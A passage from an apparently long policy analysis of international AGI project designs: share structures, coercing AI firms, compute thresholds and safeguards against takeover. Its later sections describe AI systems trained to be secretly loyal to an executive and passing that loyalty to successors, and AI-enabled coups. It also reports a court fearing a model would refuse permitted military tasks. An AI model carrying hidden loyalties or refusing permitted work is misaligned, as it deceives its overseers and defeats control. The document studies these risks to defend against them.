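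Bostrom, who co-wrote the race model described earlier, sees today's industry as a rough version of this plan. He leaves open whether there should be several competing companies or a single "AGI Corp". The government might support a single company by subsidising it, waiving antitrust law so that it could buy its competitors, and restricting their access to chips. He offers the plan tentatively, for comparison with other proposals.

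The main attraction of Bostrom's proposal is that governments would not have to negotiate a new institution or find hundreds of billions of dollars. Wide ownership should also give powerful people in many countries a reason to protect the company. A Chinese official with money in an American developer might be slightly less willing to sabotage it, and an American senator with shares might oppose seizing it. Bostrom would let even rival countries invest, perhaps up to 20 percent each.

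He would separate profits from votes by creating classes of shares. In his illustration, Class A shares have one vote each, Class B ten and Class C 1,000, but all three earn the same profit. Anyone could buy Class A. Classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that accepted certain rules on responsible AI, and founders and other important parties could receive Class C.

He gives no numbers of shares, but they would make an enormous difference. The table shows one possible division of every 1,000 shares.

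| Class | Shares | Share of profits | Votes | Share of votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 900 | 90% | 900 | 23% |
| B | 98 | 9.8% | 980 | 25% |
| C | 2 | 0.2% | 2,000 | 52% |

Whoever held the two Class C shares would control the company. If China bought 200 Class A shares, it would get 20 percent of the profits and 5 percent of the votes. Bostrom says that both votes and profits should ideally be widely distributed, but the share classes don't ensure this.

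### Would it be fairer than a national project?

A nationalised American project would exclude non-Americans, about 95.8 percent of humanity, from ownership. Bostrom measures inequality of ownership with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything.

To calculate it, line up everyone in the world from the poorest to the richest and plot the share of the total that each fraction of the population owns. This is the Lorenz curve. If B is the area under the curve, the Gini coefficient is

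G = 1 − 2B.

Now suppose that a fraction p of humanity owns the whole project in equal parts. The curve stays at zero until it reaches these owners, then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle with base p and height 1, so B = p/2 and

G = 1 − p.

For the United States, p = 0.042, so G = 0.958. Bostrom puts G for the world's wealth at about 0.89. He has no direct measurement for shares, but estimates 0.90 to 0.92 because rich people hold more of their wealth in shares. On this measure, open investment would be slightly more equal than an American project, even if the project benefited every American equally. Taxes on the companies' profits would spread the money further.

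The calculation is an argument against a purely American project, but not against a coalition. The nine founding countries in Forethought's plan have about 760 million people, or 9.4 percent of humanity. If their citizens owned the project equally, G would be about 0.91, in the middle of Bostrom's range for shares.

Forethought's plan would give those citizens unequal shares of the project, but it would also give something to everyone else. The United States would have 52 percent, the other eight founders 15 percent between them, and compliant countries 10 percent. In an unfavourable case, a handful of billionaires would buy the remaining 23 percent. If governments shared their profits equally among their citizens, G would then be about 0.85, or about 0.87 if China stayed out and received nothing. Both figures are lower than Bostrom's estimate for open investment before taxes.

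These comparisons assume that governments would pass the money on, which Bostrom rightly doubts. A Gini coefficient for profits also doesn't measure control. In the example above, two shares in every thousand could decide what the company did, even if ownership were as equal as the stock market allows. Even ordinary shareholders often leave their votes to others. Bostrom notes that three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies.

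He also acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but asks what realistic alternative would give them more. Governments and charities could buy shares on their behalf. But the free stake in Forethought's plan would be better for a government that cannot afford many shares.

### Who can buy the shares now?

Most people still cannot buy shares directly in OpenAI or Anthropic. They can get some exposure by buying shares in Microsoft, Google, Amazon or Nvidia, but those companies also have many other businesses. A reader of Bostrom's paper suggested that governments would have to make AGI companies list on a stock exchange.

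Foreign investors are already putting money into AI companies. Investors from the United Arab Emirates joined OpenAI's November funding round, and the Saudi company Humain invested $3 billion in xAI in February. OpenAI has postponed listing its shares but is working with banks to raise money from wealthy and ordinary investors. Anthropic plans to list, and some investors expect it to be valued at about $1.5 trillion, according to Al Bayan's *تمويل بـ11 مليار دولار يرفع قيمة أوبن إيه آي إلى 1.25 تريليون*.

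A stock-market listing would increase disclosure, because companies would have to publish regular accounts and whistleblowers would have stronger protections. Bostrom lists both among the reasons developers stay private, since the information could help their competitors. One of his suggestions is to list in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda, where the requirements are lighter. More people could then invest, but they and the public would get less information than under stricter listing rules.

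### What is a promise not to expropriate worth?

In the August 2025 version of his paper, Bostrom argues that American law protects shareholders better than it protects treaty partners. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue in American courts. But Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, and the other countries then have no remedy in those courts.

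His clearest example is the Manhattan Project. In 1943 and 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to cooperate on atomic energy during and after the war. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from the technology it had helped develop. Britain then had to build its own bomb at great expense.

Another of his examples weakens his argument. An 1868 treaty guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux, but the US government seized the land after prospectors found gold there. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that this had been an illegal taking and awarded the Sioux about $100 million. They have refused the money, which has grown to around $2 billion, because they want the land. Property law gave them a remedy, but only after a century and only in cash. Similarly, a foreign government that had bought shares to gain a say over AGI might lose that say and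 receive only money in return.

Bostrom proposes technical and physical safeguards in addition to the courts. A company could place data centres and weights in several countries, so that no single government could seize everything. Data centres could also require regular coded messages from a group of countries, and shut down if too few of them sent one. If the host broke its promises, a two-thirds majority of the group could then stop the company's computers by withholding their messages. These measures are closer to real shared control than any of the share classes. But the host would have to let foreign governments switch off its most valuable company, and negotiating that would be about as hard as negotiating the treaty that open investment is supposed to make unnecessary.

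### What could the host still do?

The host could keep every promise to shareholders and still refuse to let other countries use the technology. Bostrom accepts that the US government might restrict sales of the best models on security grounds, abroad and at home. The government did this to Anthropic in June 2026. A German investor in the company would have kept their shares but lost access to Fable 5.

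An American government committee also reviews foreign investments in sensitive companies. It can block large purchases, cap foreign ownership, or restrict foreign owners' votes and access to information. It would probably scrutinize Chinese investment most closely, even though that investment would do the most to ease a race.

Bostrom does not expect shares to persuade rivals to abandon their own projects. He thinks shares might make those projects slightly less urgent, and he expects rivals to be more hostile to a national American project that offered them no profits. This is plausible for a country that mainly worries about missing out on wealth, but shares do little for one that fears an attack, because dividends would not protect it. Bostrom suggests adding arms-control or non-aggression agreements to address that fear, but governments could combine those with almost any ownership structure.

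Foreign governments may also find the financial terms worse than in a treaty project. The country where a company is incorporated collects most of the tax on its profits, so the United States would collect its tax before foreign shareholders were paid. Bostrom concedes that other countries would probably get better tax treatment in an "Intelsat for AGI".

### How does Bostrom answer his critics?

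Readers on the forum LessWrong raised several objections. One argued that the plan would legitimise huge fortunes for founders and early investors who had, in this reader's view, made a catastrophe more likely. The reader had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, for fear of adding to the danger from AI.

Bostrom replied that people had invested under the existing rules and that governments should be reluctant to take the proceeds away afterwards. They could still tax the largest gains more heavily, for example with an extra 10 percentage points on incomes above $1 trillion. He considers taxes approaching 100 percent incompatible with the model. Between those extremes is a wide range of taxes where the host government and investors would disagree about whether it was breaking its promise, so the promise would need to specify a maximum tax rate.

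Another reader complained that the plan lets companies do as they like. Bostrom answered that governments would regulate them, and that either the company or the government could veto a dangerous model. A purely governmental project has only one veto. The company's veto is useful if officials want to deploy something reckless, but the government could override it. Bostrom notes that the US government can use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept and prioritise its orders. The company is also unlikely to use its veto when it stands to profit from the model.

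A third objection was that executives can use a company for their own purposes even when millions of people own shares, and that the developers of a superintelligence could train it to favour themselves over other shareholders. Bostrom pointed out that officials and heads of charities also misuse their positions, and asked why companies should be worse. He thought the answer might depend on how much one trusted the particular people likely to lead a company or a government project.

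That reply is fair as a comparison with a secretive national project, but weaker against a coalition, where officials from several governments would have reason to watch one another. Shareholders can replace a company's directors only if they have enough votes and find out about the misconduct in time, and people who own no shares cannot vote the directors out.

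## Could companies be forced to take part, and why might they agree?

Governments could stop AI companies' large training runs with a law and inspectors, but forcing the companies to build AGI well would be much harder because their researchers could resign. Governments would therefore probably have to combine a ban on frontier training outside the project with an offer that companies and their staff would accept.

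### What can a government make a company do?

The table lists five kinds of pressure, from mildest to most severe. It describes American law because most of the leading developers are American.

| Measure | What it can make a company do | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditions on chips and contracts | Accept oversight in return for new chips or government business | Weak against a company that has enough chips and other customers |
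| Priority orders under the Defense Production Act | Accept a government order and fill it before other orders | May not cover a new kind of model or the removal of safety limits |
| Ban on large training runs | Stop, or ask for permission | Does not bring the company's weights or staff into the project |
| Forced merger | Combine with its rivals | Needs a new law, and staff can leave |
| Nationalisation | Hand over its shares or property for fair compensation | Needs approval from Congress, and staff can leave |

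Belfield would let companies buy the newest chips only if they followed safety rules, which would become stricter over time. At first, a company would only have to tell the government about a planned frontier training run. Later it would submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, as the operators of nuclear power plants already do. Eventually it might need permission to train a model and to release it. The pressure would build slowly, because a company that refused could keep using the chips it already owned until they were out of date. Export controls do not cover sales inside the United States, so Congress would probably have to pass a law first.

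The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to prioritise orders needed for national defence. Presidents have used it to obtain Covid supplies, baby formula and gas for California's utilities, according to the Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). In a 2023 order, President Biden used it to make AI developers share safety test results, though President Trump later repealed the order. In these cases the government wanted goods or information that companies could already supply. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, says no one has used the Act to make a company produce something it considers unsafe.

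A company could also argue that the Act covers only commercially available goods, not custom software, as a consultant suggests in Mint's *Hegseth sets Friday deadline for Anthropic to drop AI safeguards*. That argument might be even stronger for an AGI model built to a project's specifications. The Act is also meant for American defence, so the president would have to explain why it applied to a model that foreign governments partly owned.

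A ban on large training runs would be easier to enforce. Belfield describes how auditors could check data centres without learning what a company is computing, by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run would not reply in time, and the government could halt the run and punish the company. A ban would also cost the government little, because American courts rarely make it pay compensation for a general safety rule that leaves a business with other ways to use its property.

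A forced merger would be much more complicated. Antitrust officials can block mergers, but no general American law lets them order two healthy companies to merge, so Congress would have to pass one and decide how much of the new company each set of owners received. Google DeepMind would be especially difficult to merge, because it has no share price of its own and Google uses its models throughout its products.

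Nationalisation also requires approval from Congress. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him return them because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, think the US government is unlikely to take over AI companies all at once, for legal, political and practical reasons. They expect it to gain control step by step, using whichever measures seem necessary for national security. Events in 2026 fit this prediction fairly well. The government restricted exports of Anthropic's models, discussed taking shares in OpenAI and arranged to review new models before release, without owning a leading developer.

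### What would it cost to buy the companies?

OpenAI's November valuation was $1.25 trillion. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and closed the day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club* (2026). Buying both companies would cost the government about $3 trillion, before it spent anything on training. This is roughly four times what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest in 2026.

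If governments bought the companies jointly and split the cost as in Forethought's plan, the United States would pay $1.56 trillion and the eight other founding members $450 billion. A negotiated purchase would probably cost more, because buyers usually have to pay more than the market price. With a 30 percent premium, the total would be $3.9 trillion.

The valuation date would matter a lot. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its initial share offering price and about $2 trillion when trading opened, so the bill could have changed by $500 billion in a day. In a merger, OpenAI's owners would have received between 38 and 45 percent of the new company, depending on which value was used.

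A government could lower the price of buying the companies by banning frontier training first. If the ban halved their value, they would cost $1.5 trillion, but the owners would sue for the other half, arguing that the ban and the purchase were parts of one plan.

The buyer would also take on the companies' debts and contracts. Anthropic has promised to buy nearly $900 billion of computing power, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). A project could use much of that computing power, but if it stopped selling Anthropic's products, taxpayers would have to replace the revenue meant to pay for it.

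A purchase would not guarantee that the researchers stayed, either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and six co-founders own about 10 percent of the company. A purchase at the closing price would pay them about $175 billion and take away their main financial reason to stay.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Defense Department's attempt to make Anthropic change its terms is the best recent test of how much pressure an AI company can resist. In 2025 the department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to NPR's *Hegseth threatens to cancel Anthropic's $200 million contract over "woke AI" concerns* (2026). Anthropic's model, Claude, was the first the department cleared for classified work.

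That September the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The other three companies accepted the department's terms.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei to give in by Friday. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would cancel the contract and either label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain or invoke the Defense Production Act. An official told the Washington Post that the Pentagon would use the company's technology "regardless of if they want to or not" (Copp and Duncan, *Hegseth threatens to force AI firm to share tech, escalating Anthropic standoff*). The threats were hard to reconcile, because invoking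 the Act implied that the military couldn't do without Claude, while the supply-chain label implied that Claude was too risky to use.

Anthropic refused, and Hegseth chose to exclude it. On 4 March he labelled the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Two courts have since reached opposite results. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) attributes the difference to how each law defines the risk.

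| | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who might interfere with the system | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal trial court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | 27 August: the label was unlawful, and the court permanently blocked it | 25 September: the label was lawful, by two votes to one |

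In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising it. In Washington, the majority on a federal appeals court said that Anthropic's intentions did not matter. Because the company trains restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would refuse a task the military considered necessary and permitted by the contract, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also excused the Pentagon for skipping legally required steps before excluding a supplier, saying that the steps would have made no difference. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic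 as supply chain risk*.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the ruling does not apply to the rest of the federal government.

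The pressure did not make Anthropic change its terms. A $200 million contract is about 0.01% of the company's value less than two months after the appeal ruling. But the department could turn to three competitors that had accepted its terms. Threatening to withhold contracts can help a government find a willing supplier, but it has little effect on an unwilling one with plenty of other customers. The export controls on Fable 5 were far more effective, since Anthropic switched the model off the same day.

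The appeals ruling could also cause trouble for an international project. If the project's members agreed to limit a model's behaviour and an American contractor built in those limits, the Pentagon might designate the contractor a supply chain risk. The treaty, and the American law implementing it, would have to protect companies that followed the members' instructions.

According to The Week's *Hegseth gives Anthopic ultimatum on guardrails* (2026), Lawfare, an online publication about national security law, had a more basic objection that a minister and a chief executive were haggling over how the military uses AI when Congress should be deciding. An international project could repeat this problem if governments negotiated its limits privately with a contractor.

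### Should governments nationalise AI?

Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that "oligarchs" should not control something that threatens people's jobs, freedom and lives. He objects to companies proposing how much harm should trigger government action, citing an Anthropic proposal for regulators to block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. His reading of this as permission to harm up to 50 is unfair, because murder and negligence would still be illegal. But he has a point that the company being regulated should not choose that threshold.

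A more limited kind of public ownership has an American precedent. In 1921 the carmaker Henry Ford offered to buy the government's factories at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River, and lease the dam there. Congress rejected the offer, and the site later became part of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim uses this history to argue for more public control over computing power, electricity, data and some models, such as those for national defence. The precedent fits building a new public data centre better than buying OpenAI, because at Muscle Shoals the government only had to keep what it already owned.

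Adam Thierer opposes every form of nationalisation in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls full government ownership "hard" nationalisation, and public shareholdings or profit-sharing deals "soft". (Cheng and Katzke use the word more broadly, for many kinds of government control.) Thierer argues that in a market, companies try different ideas and some fail, which reveals what works. If the government owned the companies, officials would have to choose which firms, technical methods and uses to support. He expects this to reduce competition and innovation and to threaten free speech. He would rather deal with AI's problems through taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

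The argument from discovery is convincing for ordinary products, because a bad one loses money and disappears, but it is weaker for a system that could cause a catastrophe before anyone had time to learn from the failure. His worry about freedom is harder to answer. In 2026 Anthropic, as a private company, could refuse to let the military use its model for mass surveillance and take the government to court. If the government had owned the company, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth could probably have replaced its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

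Belfield's worry that a purely national project would alarm rivals also applies to nationalisation. Buying the companies jointly with allies would ease that worry, but it would cost as much and still leave officials choosing which ideas to pursue.

### What could governments offer?

The simplest incentive to offer companies is money. In Forethought's plan, the project would pay for the very large training runs. Forethought adds that governments can commission power plants, waive environmental restrictions and change planning rules, which companies cannot do themselves.

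How attractive public money is depends on the company. OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion in November but got $15 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, or $11 billion, according to Deutscher's (2026) *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. Anthropic raised over $107 billion when it listed, but this covers only about an eighth of its computing commitments. Both companies would find public money more attractive if investors became reluctant to keep paying for data centres.

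A fee alone would not persuade companies to take part. At the Los Alamos rate, a contractor would earn $20 billion from a $1 trillion run, but a ban that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost its owners $125 billion. Companies would therefore want shares in the project or the right to sell its models. Forethought's draft treaty invites companies with a market value above $1 trillion, which now include Anthropic, to become non-voting members.

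Governments could also offer companies relief from the race, since a ban would slow them all down together. In July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, so they are at least willing to publicly support the idea of controlling the pace. But the endorsement does not legally oblige either company to join a government project, give up its weights or stop a training run while its rivals continue.

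What Sam Altman has reportedly told OpenAI's staff suggests how far the company is from making such a commitment. Inc. Russia relays a report by The Information, based on unnamed sources, that he described three possible futures:

- an international agency would inspect developers, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites
- the large companies would merge into a body like CERN, or work under one, and it would supply models to member countries
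- one developer would become so powerful through self-improving AI that it could cut off everyone else's computing power

The CERN-like body closely resembles an international AGI project, and OpenAI's leaders plan to decide within a year which position to take. But Altman also said that there were hardly any workable proposals for limiting the speed of AI development, and that OpenAI could not currently let itself fall behind its rivals. A binding limit on OpenAI and its rivals would address that concern, though a voluntary one probably would not.

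Legal protection is another possible benefit. Competitors that agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already lets the government set up voluntary agreements with industry, and gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for actions they take under those agreements. Companies might also want limits on their liability if a project's model caused harm. Protecting a contractor that had followed the project's instructions would be reasonable, but a company that expected protection even when careless would have less reason to be careful.

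Such protection would also help the companies that are already ahead. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia oppose the safety standards body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are creating, because they think it would shield the market leaders from competition. Those three companies have not agreed on the body's main rules. Their consent to an international project would be even harder to get if it hired only one of them, since the other two would have to obey the ban without receiving the contract.

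### Why a fixed computing limit would fail

Companies would give up less if they could keep selling other kinds of AI. Forethought's draft treaty would require permission only for training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, about 50 times the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4. That threshold may already be too low to exempt the newest commercial models. If the largest runs have grown steadily from GPT-4 in 2023 towards the size Belfield thought possible by 2030, they reached about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026.

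The limit would also stop working as algorithms improved. Suppose that developers need a third as much computation each year to reach the same level of capability. A model that requires 10²⁷ FLOP today would then require

C = 10²⁷ / 3ᵗ

after t years. After two years it would need one ninth as much, or about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and anyone could train it without permission. The table also shows how many Nvidia H100 chips a three-month run would need, if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

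| Years | Computation needed | H100 chips needed for three months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 110,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 35,000 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4,000 |

After four years, the model would need less computation than GPT-4 did. To keep it under control, the project would have to cut the limit to a third each year. Inspectors would have to watch many more data centres, and more and more companies would need permission for work that used to be legal without it.

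Forethought would let the project change the limit, but does not say whether it should rise or fall. Belfield expects limits to rise, because he wants regulators to look only at the few largest models at any given time. A rising limit suits a government that wants to know what the leading companies are doing, but preventing other companies from getting a particular dangerous ability requires a falling one.

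Yearly cuts would be too slow in an intelligence explosion. If algorithms became 100,000 times more efficient in a year, a model that had needed 10²⁷ FLOP to train would need only 10²², and someone with four H100 chips could train it in three months.

### Could governments restrict only the dangerous abilities?

William MacAskill, the philosopher who wrote Forethought's plan, would prefer to restrict what a model can do. His main concern is AI that can automate AI research, because it could start an intelligence explosion. Under the draft treaty, members allowed to do a large training run would have to accept inspections to show that they were not giving the model this ability. In a related note, Forethought proposes encouraging helpful abilities, such as forecasting and ethical reasoning. With this approach, companies could keep most of their business, which might persuade them to support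 the project, and countries would have less reason to race. MacAskill is not sure that restricting models in this way is technically possible.

AI research consists largely of ordinary work such as writing and fixing code, running experiments, analysing results and reading papers. A model that can do these things for a bank or a drug company can probably do many of them for an AI developer. A company could leave AI research papers out of the training data or train the model to refuse requests for help with AI research, but users might supply the papers themselves or disguise the task.

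The treaty's wording leaves some room, because it forbids only models that can "meaningfully" automate research. Suppose that an AI can do a fraction f of the work almost instantly and that people still do the rest at their usual speed. Research then becomes

1 / (1 − f)

times faster. An assistant that does half the work doubles the speed. One that does 90 percent makes research ten times faster, and one that does 99 percent makes it 100 times faster. Governments could therefore allow useful coding assistants and still prevent the most extreme acceleration. But they would need very accurate tests, since a model that can do 90 percent of the work may look much like one that can do 99 percent.

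Restricting how companies use their models might be more practical than removing the ability. New AI methods usually need testing on large numbers of chips, so inspectors could limit how much computing power a company spent on experiments run by AI. Companies would have to reveal much more than under Belfield's chip audits, which show whether a chip is busy but not what it is doing.

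## What would stop one member or company from taking control?

To stop one member or company from taking control, Forethought's plan uses voting rules, shared control of data centres and model weights, and limits trained into the model. But a gap in the draft treaty could let the United States rewrite the rules alone. Most of the technology for locking out a government that seizes a data centre is still at the research stage, and nobody can yet check reliably whether a model is secretly loyal to someone.

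### How could one project come to dominate?

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first AGI project could in effect become a world government. Developers set out how a model should behave, and whose instructions it should follow, in a document called a model spec. If the project's board has the final say over the spec, the board controls the AGI and the systems that the AGI builds. After a large enough intelligence explosion, only the project would have superintelligence. It might then automate almost the whole economy, build an army very quickly and prevent anyone from developing a rival system, after which it would hand power back only if it chose to.

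An intelligence explosion would let one project take control only if it was fast, lasted a long time and stayed inside that project. If competitors caught up within months, the first project would have much less power. Forethought thinks nobody knows whether an explosion would meet these conditions. In a footnote to Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, MacAskill says he has become more hesitant about a joint project, partly because he now thinks an explosion driven by software alone may be fairly muted.

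The leaders of a project could also seize power at home. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. AI could replace all of them. A president might insist that military robots follow his orders, and the robots might be rushed into service before anyone decides what they should do when an order is illegal.

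AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person. A company's chief executive could tell the AI systems that do its research to make the next generation loyal to him, and that generation could pass the loyalty on until it reached systems used by the army. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 a leading company could run between one million and ten billion AI workers, if each needed as much computation as a human brain. The estimate is very uncertain, but even one million workers would be a large workforce for one person to control.

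### Is a coalition safer than a company or a single government?

A company starts with the least power, because its government has an army, can monitor it and can take it over. Forethought worries that the company might train its AGI to obey the chief executive, who could then outwit or ignore the board. If models sold to the army had a secret loyalty, the government could even lose its military advantage.

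In a secret national project, the head of state already commands the army, and few people know enough to object. Other countries could threaten war, or refuse to supply chip-making equipment, unless they got access to the model's weights.

A coalition makes it harder for one person to take over, since leaders of several countries can oppose an ally who turns authoritarian. But it would also have more military power than any one member and might control the whole chip supply chain, so outsiders would find it harder to resist. Forethought accepts this risk because it considers autocracy the greater danger. It reasons that moving from one ruler to governments representing 100 million people increases the number of people represented 100-million-fold, while including the rest of humanity increases it only about tenfold more. That may be a fair measure of how many moral views the decision-makers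 hold, but the other 90 percent of humanity would have no protection if members ignored their interests.

MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a forum version of the same note, illustrate the benefit with a simple model. Suppose each democratic leader has a 20 percent chance of wanting to make the project autocratic. If n leaders would all have to cooperate, and their wishes are independent, the risk is

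0.2ⁿ.

If each leader independently has a 20 percent chance of wanting autocracy, the chance that four leaders all want it is 0.16 percent. In Forethought's plan, the number of leaders who must agree depends on the decision. The United States can make ordinary decisions alone, so the risk for those is still 20 percent. If a major decision needs the United States and at least five of the eight other founders, the chance that enough leaders want autocracy to approve it is about 0.2 percent.

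In practice, national leaders are not independent of one another. A reader, Ebenezer Dukakis, warned that citizens might vote in national elections with the project in mind, so that one political movement could win in several countries. If there were a 5 percent chance of this happening in enough founding countries to take control, the total risk of a takeover would be at least 5 percent, and adding founders might not reduce it much. Small allies might also go along with an American president because they were afraid to refuse.

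Davidson and colleagues would avoid a central project unless it is needed to reduce other risks. If several developers have similar abilities, their models can monitor one another, whereas a government with a single supplier depends on that supplier's honesty. A coalition could make this dependence more dangerous, because a single model with secret loyalties might end up in the armed forces of nine countries.

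### The missing voting rule

Forethought's plan allocates votes by equity: 52 percent to the United States, 15 percent to the other founders, 10 percent to countries in good standing and 23 percent to later buyers.

Forethought prefers fixed voting weights to one vote per person because AGI could let countries grow their populations very quickly, for example by creating digital citizens, and the fastest-growing country could then take over. With one vote per country, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States.

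Companies cannot vote, so when they buy equity, each voting country's share of the votes goes up. The table assumes that the project counts only voting shares.

| Who owns the 23 percent | Equity that carries votes | US share of votes | Further equity the US needs on its side for two thirds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countries own all of it | 100% | 52.0% | 14.7% |
| Countries and companies own half each | 88.5% | 58.8% | 7.0% |
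| Companies own all of it | 77% | 67.5% | None |
| Companies own all of it, and countries in good standing cannot vote | 67% | 77.6% | None |

The last case is possible because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, and a country can be in good standing without joining. The United States could also have 67.5 percent on the project's first day, before anyone had bought any of the 23 percent. Other countries would have to buy more than 1 percent of the project to bring the US share below two thirds, and even then the United States would need only a small ally to get back to two thirds.

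This would matter little under the main text's double majority, because the United States would still have to persuade five other founders. But the draft treaty leaves out the requirement for the founders' consent. The omission is probably an oversight, since the appendix containing the treaty is meant to spell out the main text's proposal, but governments would be signing the treaty.

The omission is serious because amending the treaty is a major decision. With 67.5 percent of the votes, the United States could drop the treaty's limits on the model spec, postpone the deadline for permanent arrangements or lower the two-thirds threshold. The draft treaty also leaves out the kill switches and the encrypted weights, which appear only in the main text.

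Even if the founders' condition were restored, the other members would hold at most 48 percent of the votes, so they could not enforce the treaty against the United States without its consent. Members could fix this on paper by barring a country from voting on its own violations.

The plan also leaves unclear whether deployment, which is a major decision, includes using a model inside the project. If it does not, the United States could decide alone who used the most capable model and for what. Members could close this gap by voting on each new model before anyone used it. The contractor's engineers would have access too, so a company with no votes could still have a great deal of power.

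Other organisations protect their founding agreements better. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that invests in private companies, needs three fifths of its members and 85 percent of the votes to amend its agreement. The ITER fusion project requires unanimity. Under an 85 percent rule, a United States with 67.5 percent of the votes would need more than half of the remaining votes to amend the agreement. The overview is a rough note that draws heavily on conversations with language models, so negotiators would need to check the details.

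### What if the host seizes the data centres?

Suppose that, after the project has built AGI, an American president sends troops to the American sites and expels the foreign staff.

The most important question is whether the president could get a readable copy of the weights. He would have half of the project's chips and could probably find more, since most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. With a readable copy, he could run the model in commercial data centres that the founders' kill switches do not reach.

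Founders can already protect a stored copy by dividing the key to the encrypted weights, for example with Shamir's Secret Sharing, which Forethought suggests. To let any six of nine founders recover a key s, the project chooses random numbers a₁ to a₅ and draws the curve

y = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵.

Each founder receives one point on the curve. Six points determine the curve and therefore s, its height at x = 0. With only five points, every possible key still has a curve that fits, so five founders working together would learn nothing about the key.

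This protection ends when the founders unlock the weights for use. Whoever controls the machines at that moment may be able to copy the weights and use them without the founders' parts of the key.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips with their own private keys, so that only those chips could decrypt a model. It also suggests splitting the weights between two data centres, so that neither could run the model alone. With one on each side of the Atlantic, each word might take about 70 milliseconds longer, which would be tolerable for some uses but not ideal for others. However, a host missing only a small part of the model might be able to train a replacement for it.

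*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates how close 20 ways of monitoring and controlling AI chips are to being usable. The table uses these ratings where they apply.

| Safeguard | What happens if the host seizes its site | State of the technology in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data centres in several countries | The host gets only the chips on its own soil | Available |
| Shut-off command sent from abroad | The host can cut the connection first | Available |
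| Chips that need regular permission to run | They stop or slow down when permission expires, unless the host defeats the lock | Needs research |
| Key divided among founders | Stored weights stay locked, but the host keeps any unlocked copy | Available |
| Weights that only approved chips can read | The host can use the model only on those chips | Needs research |
| Training runs that need several governments' digital signatures | The host cannot start a new run on those chips | Speculative, with no prototype |
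| Inspectors on site | They can raise the alarm until the host removes them | Available |

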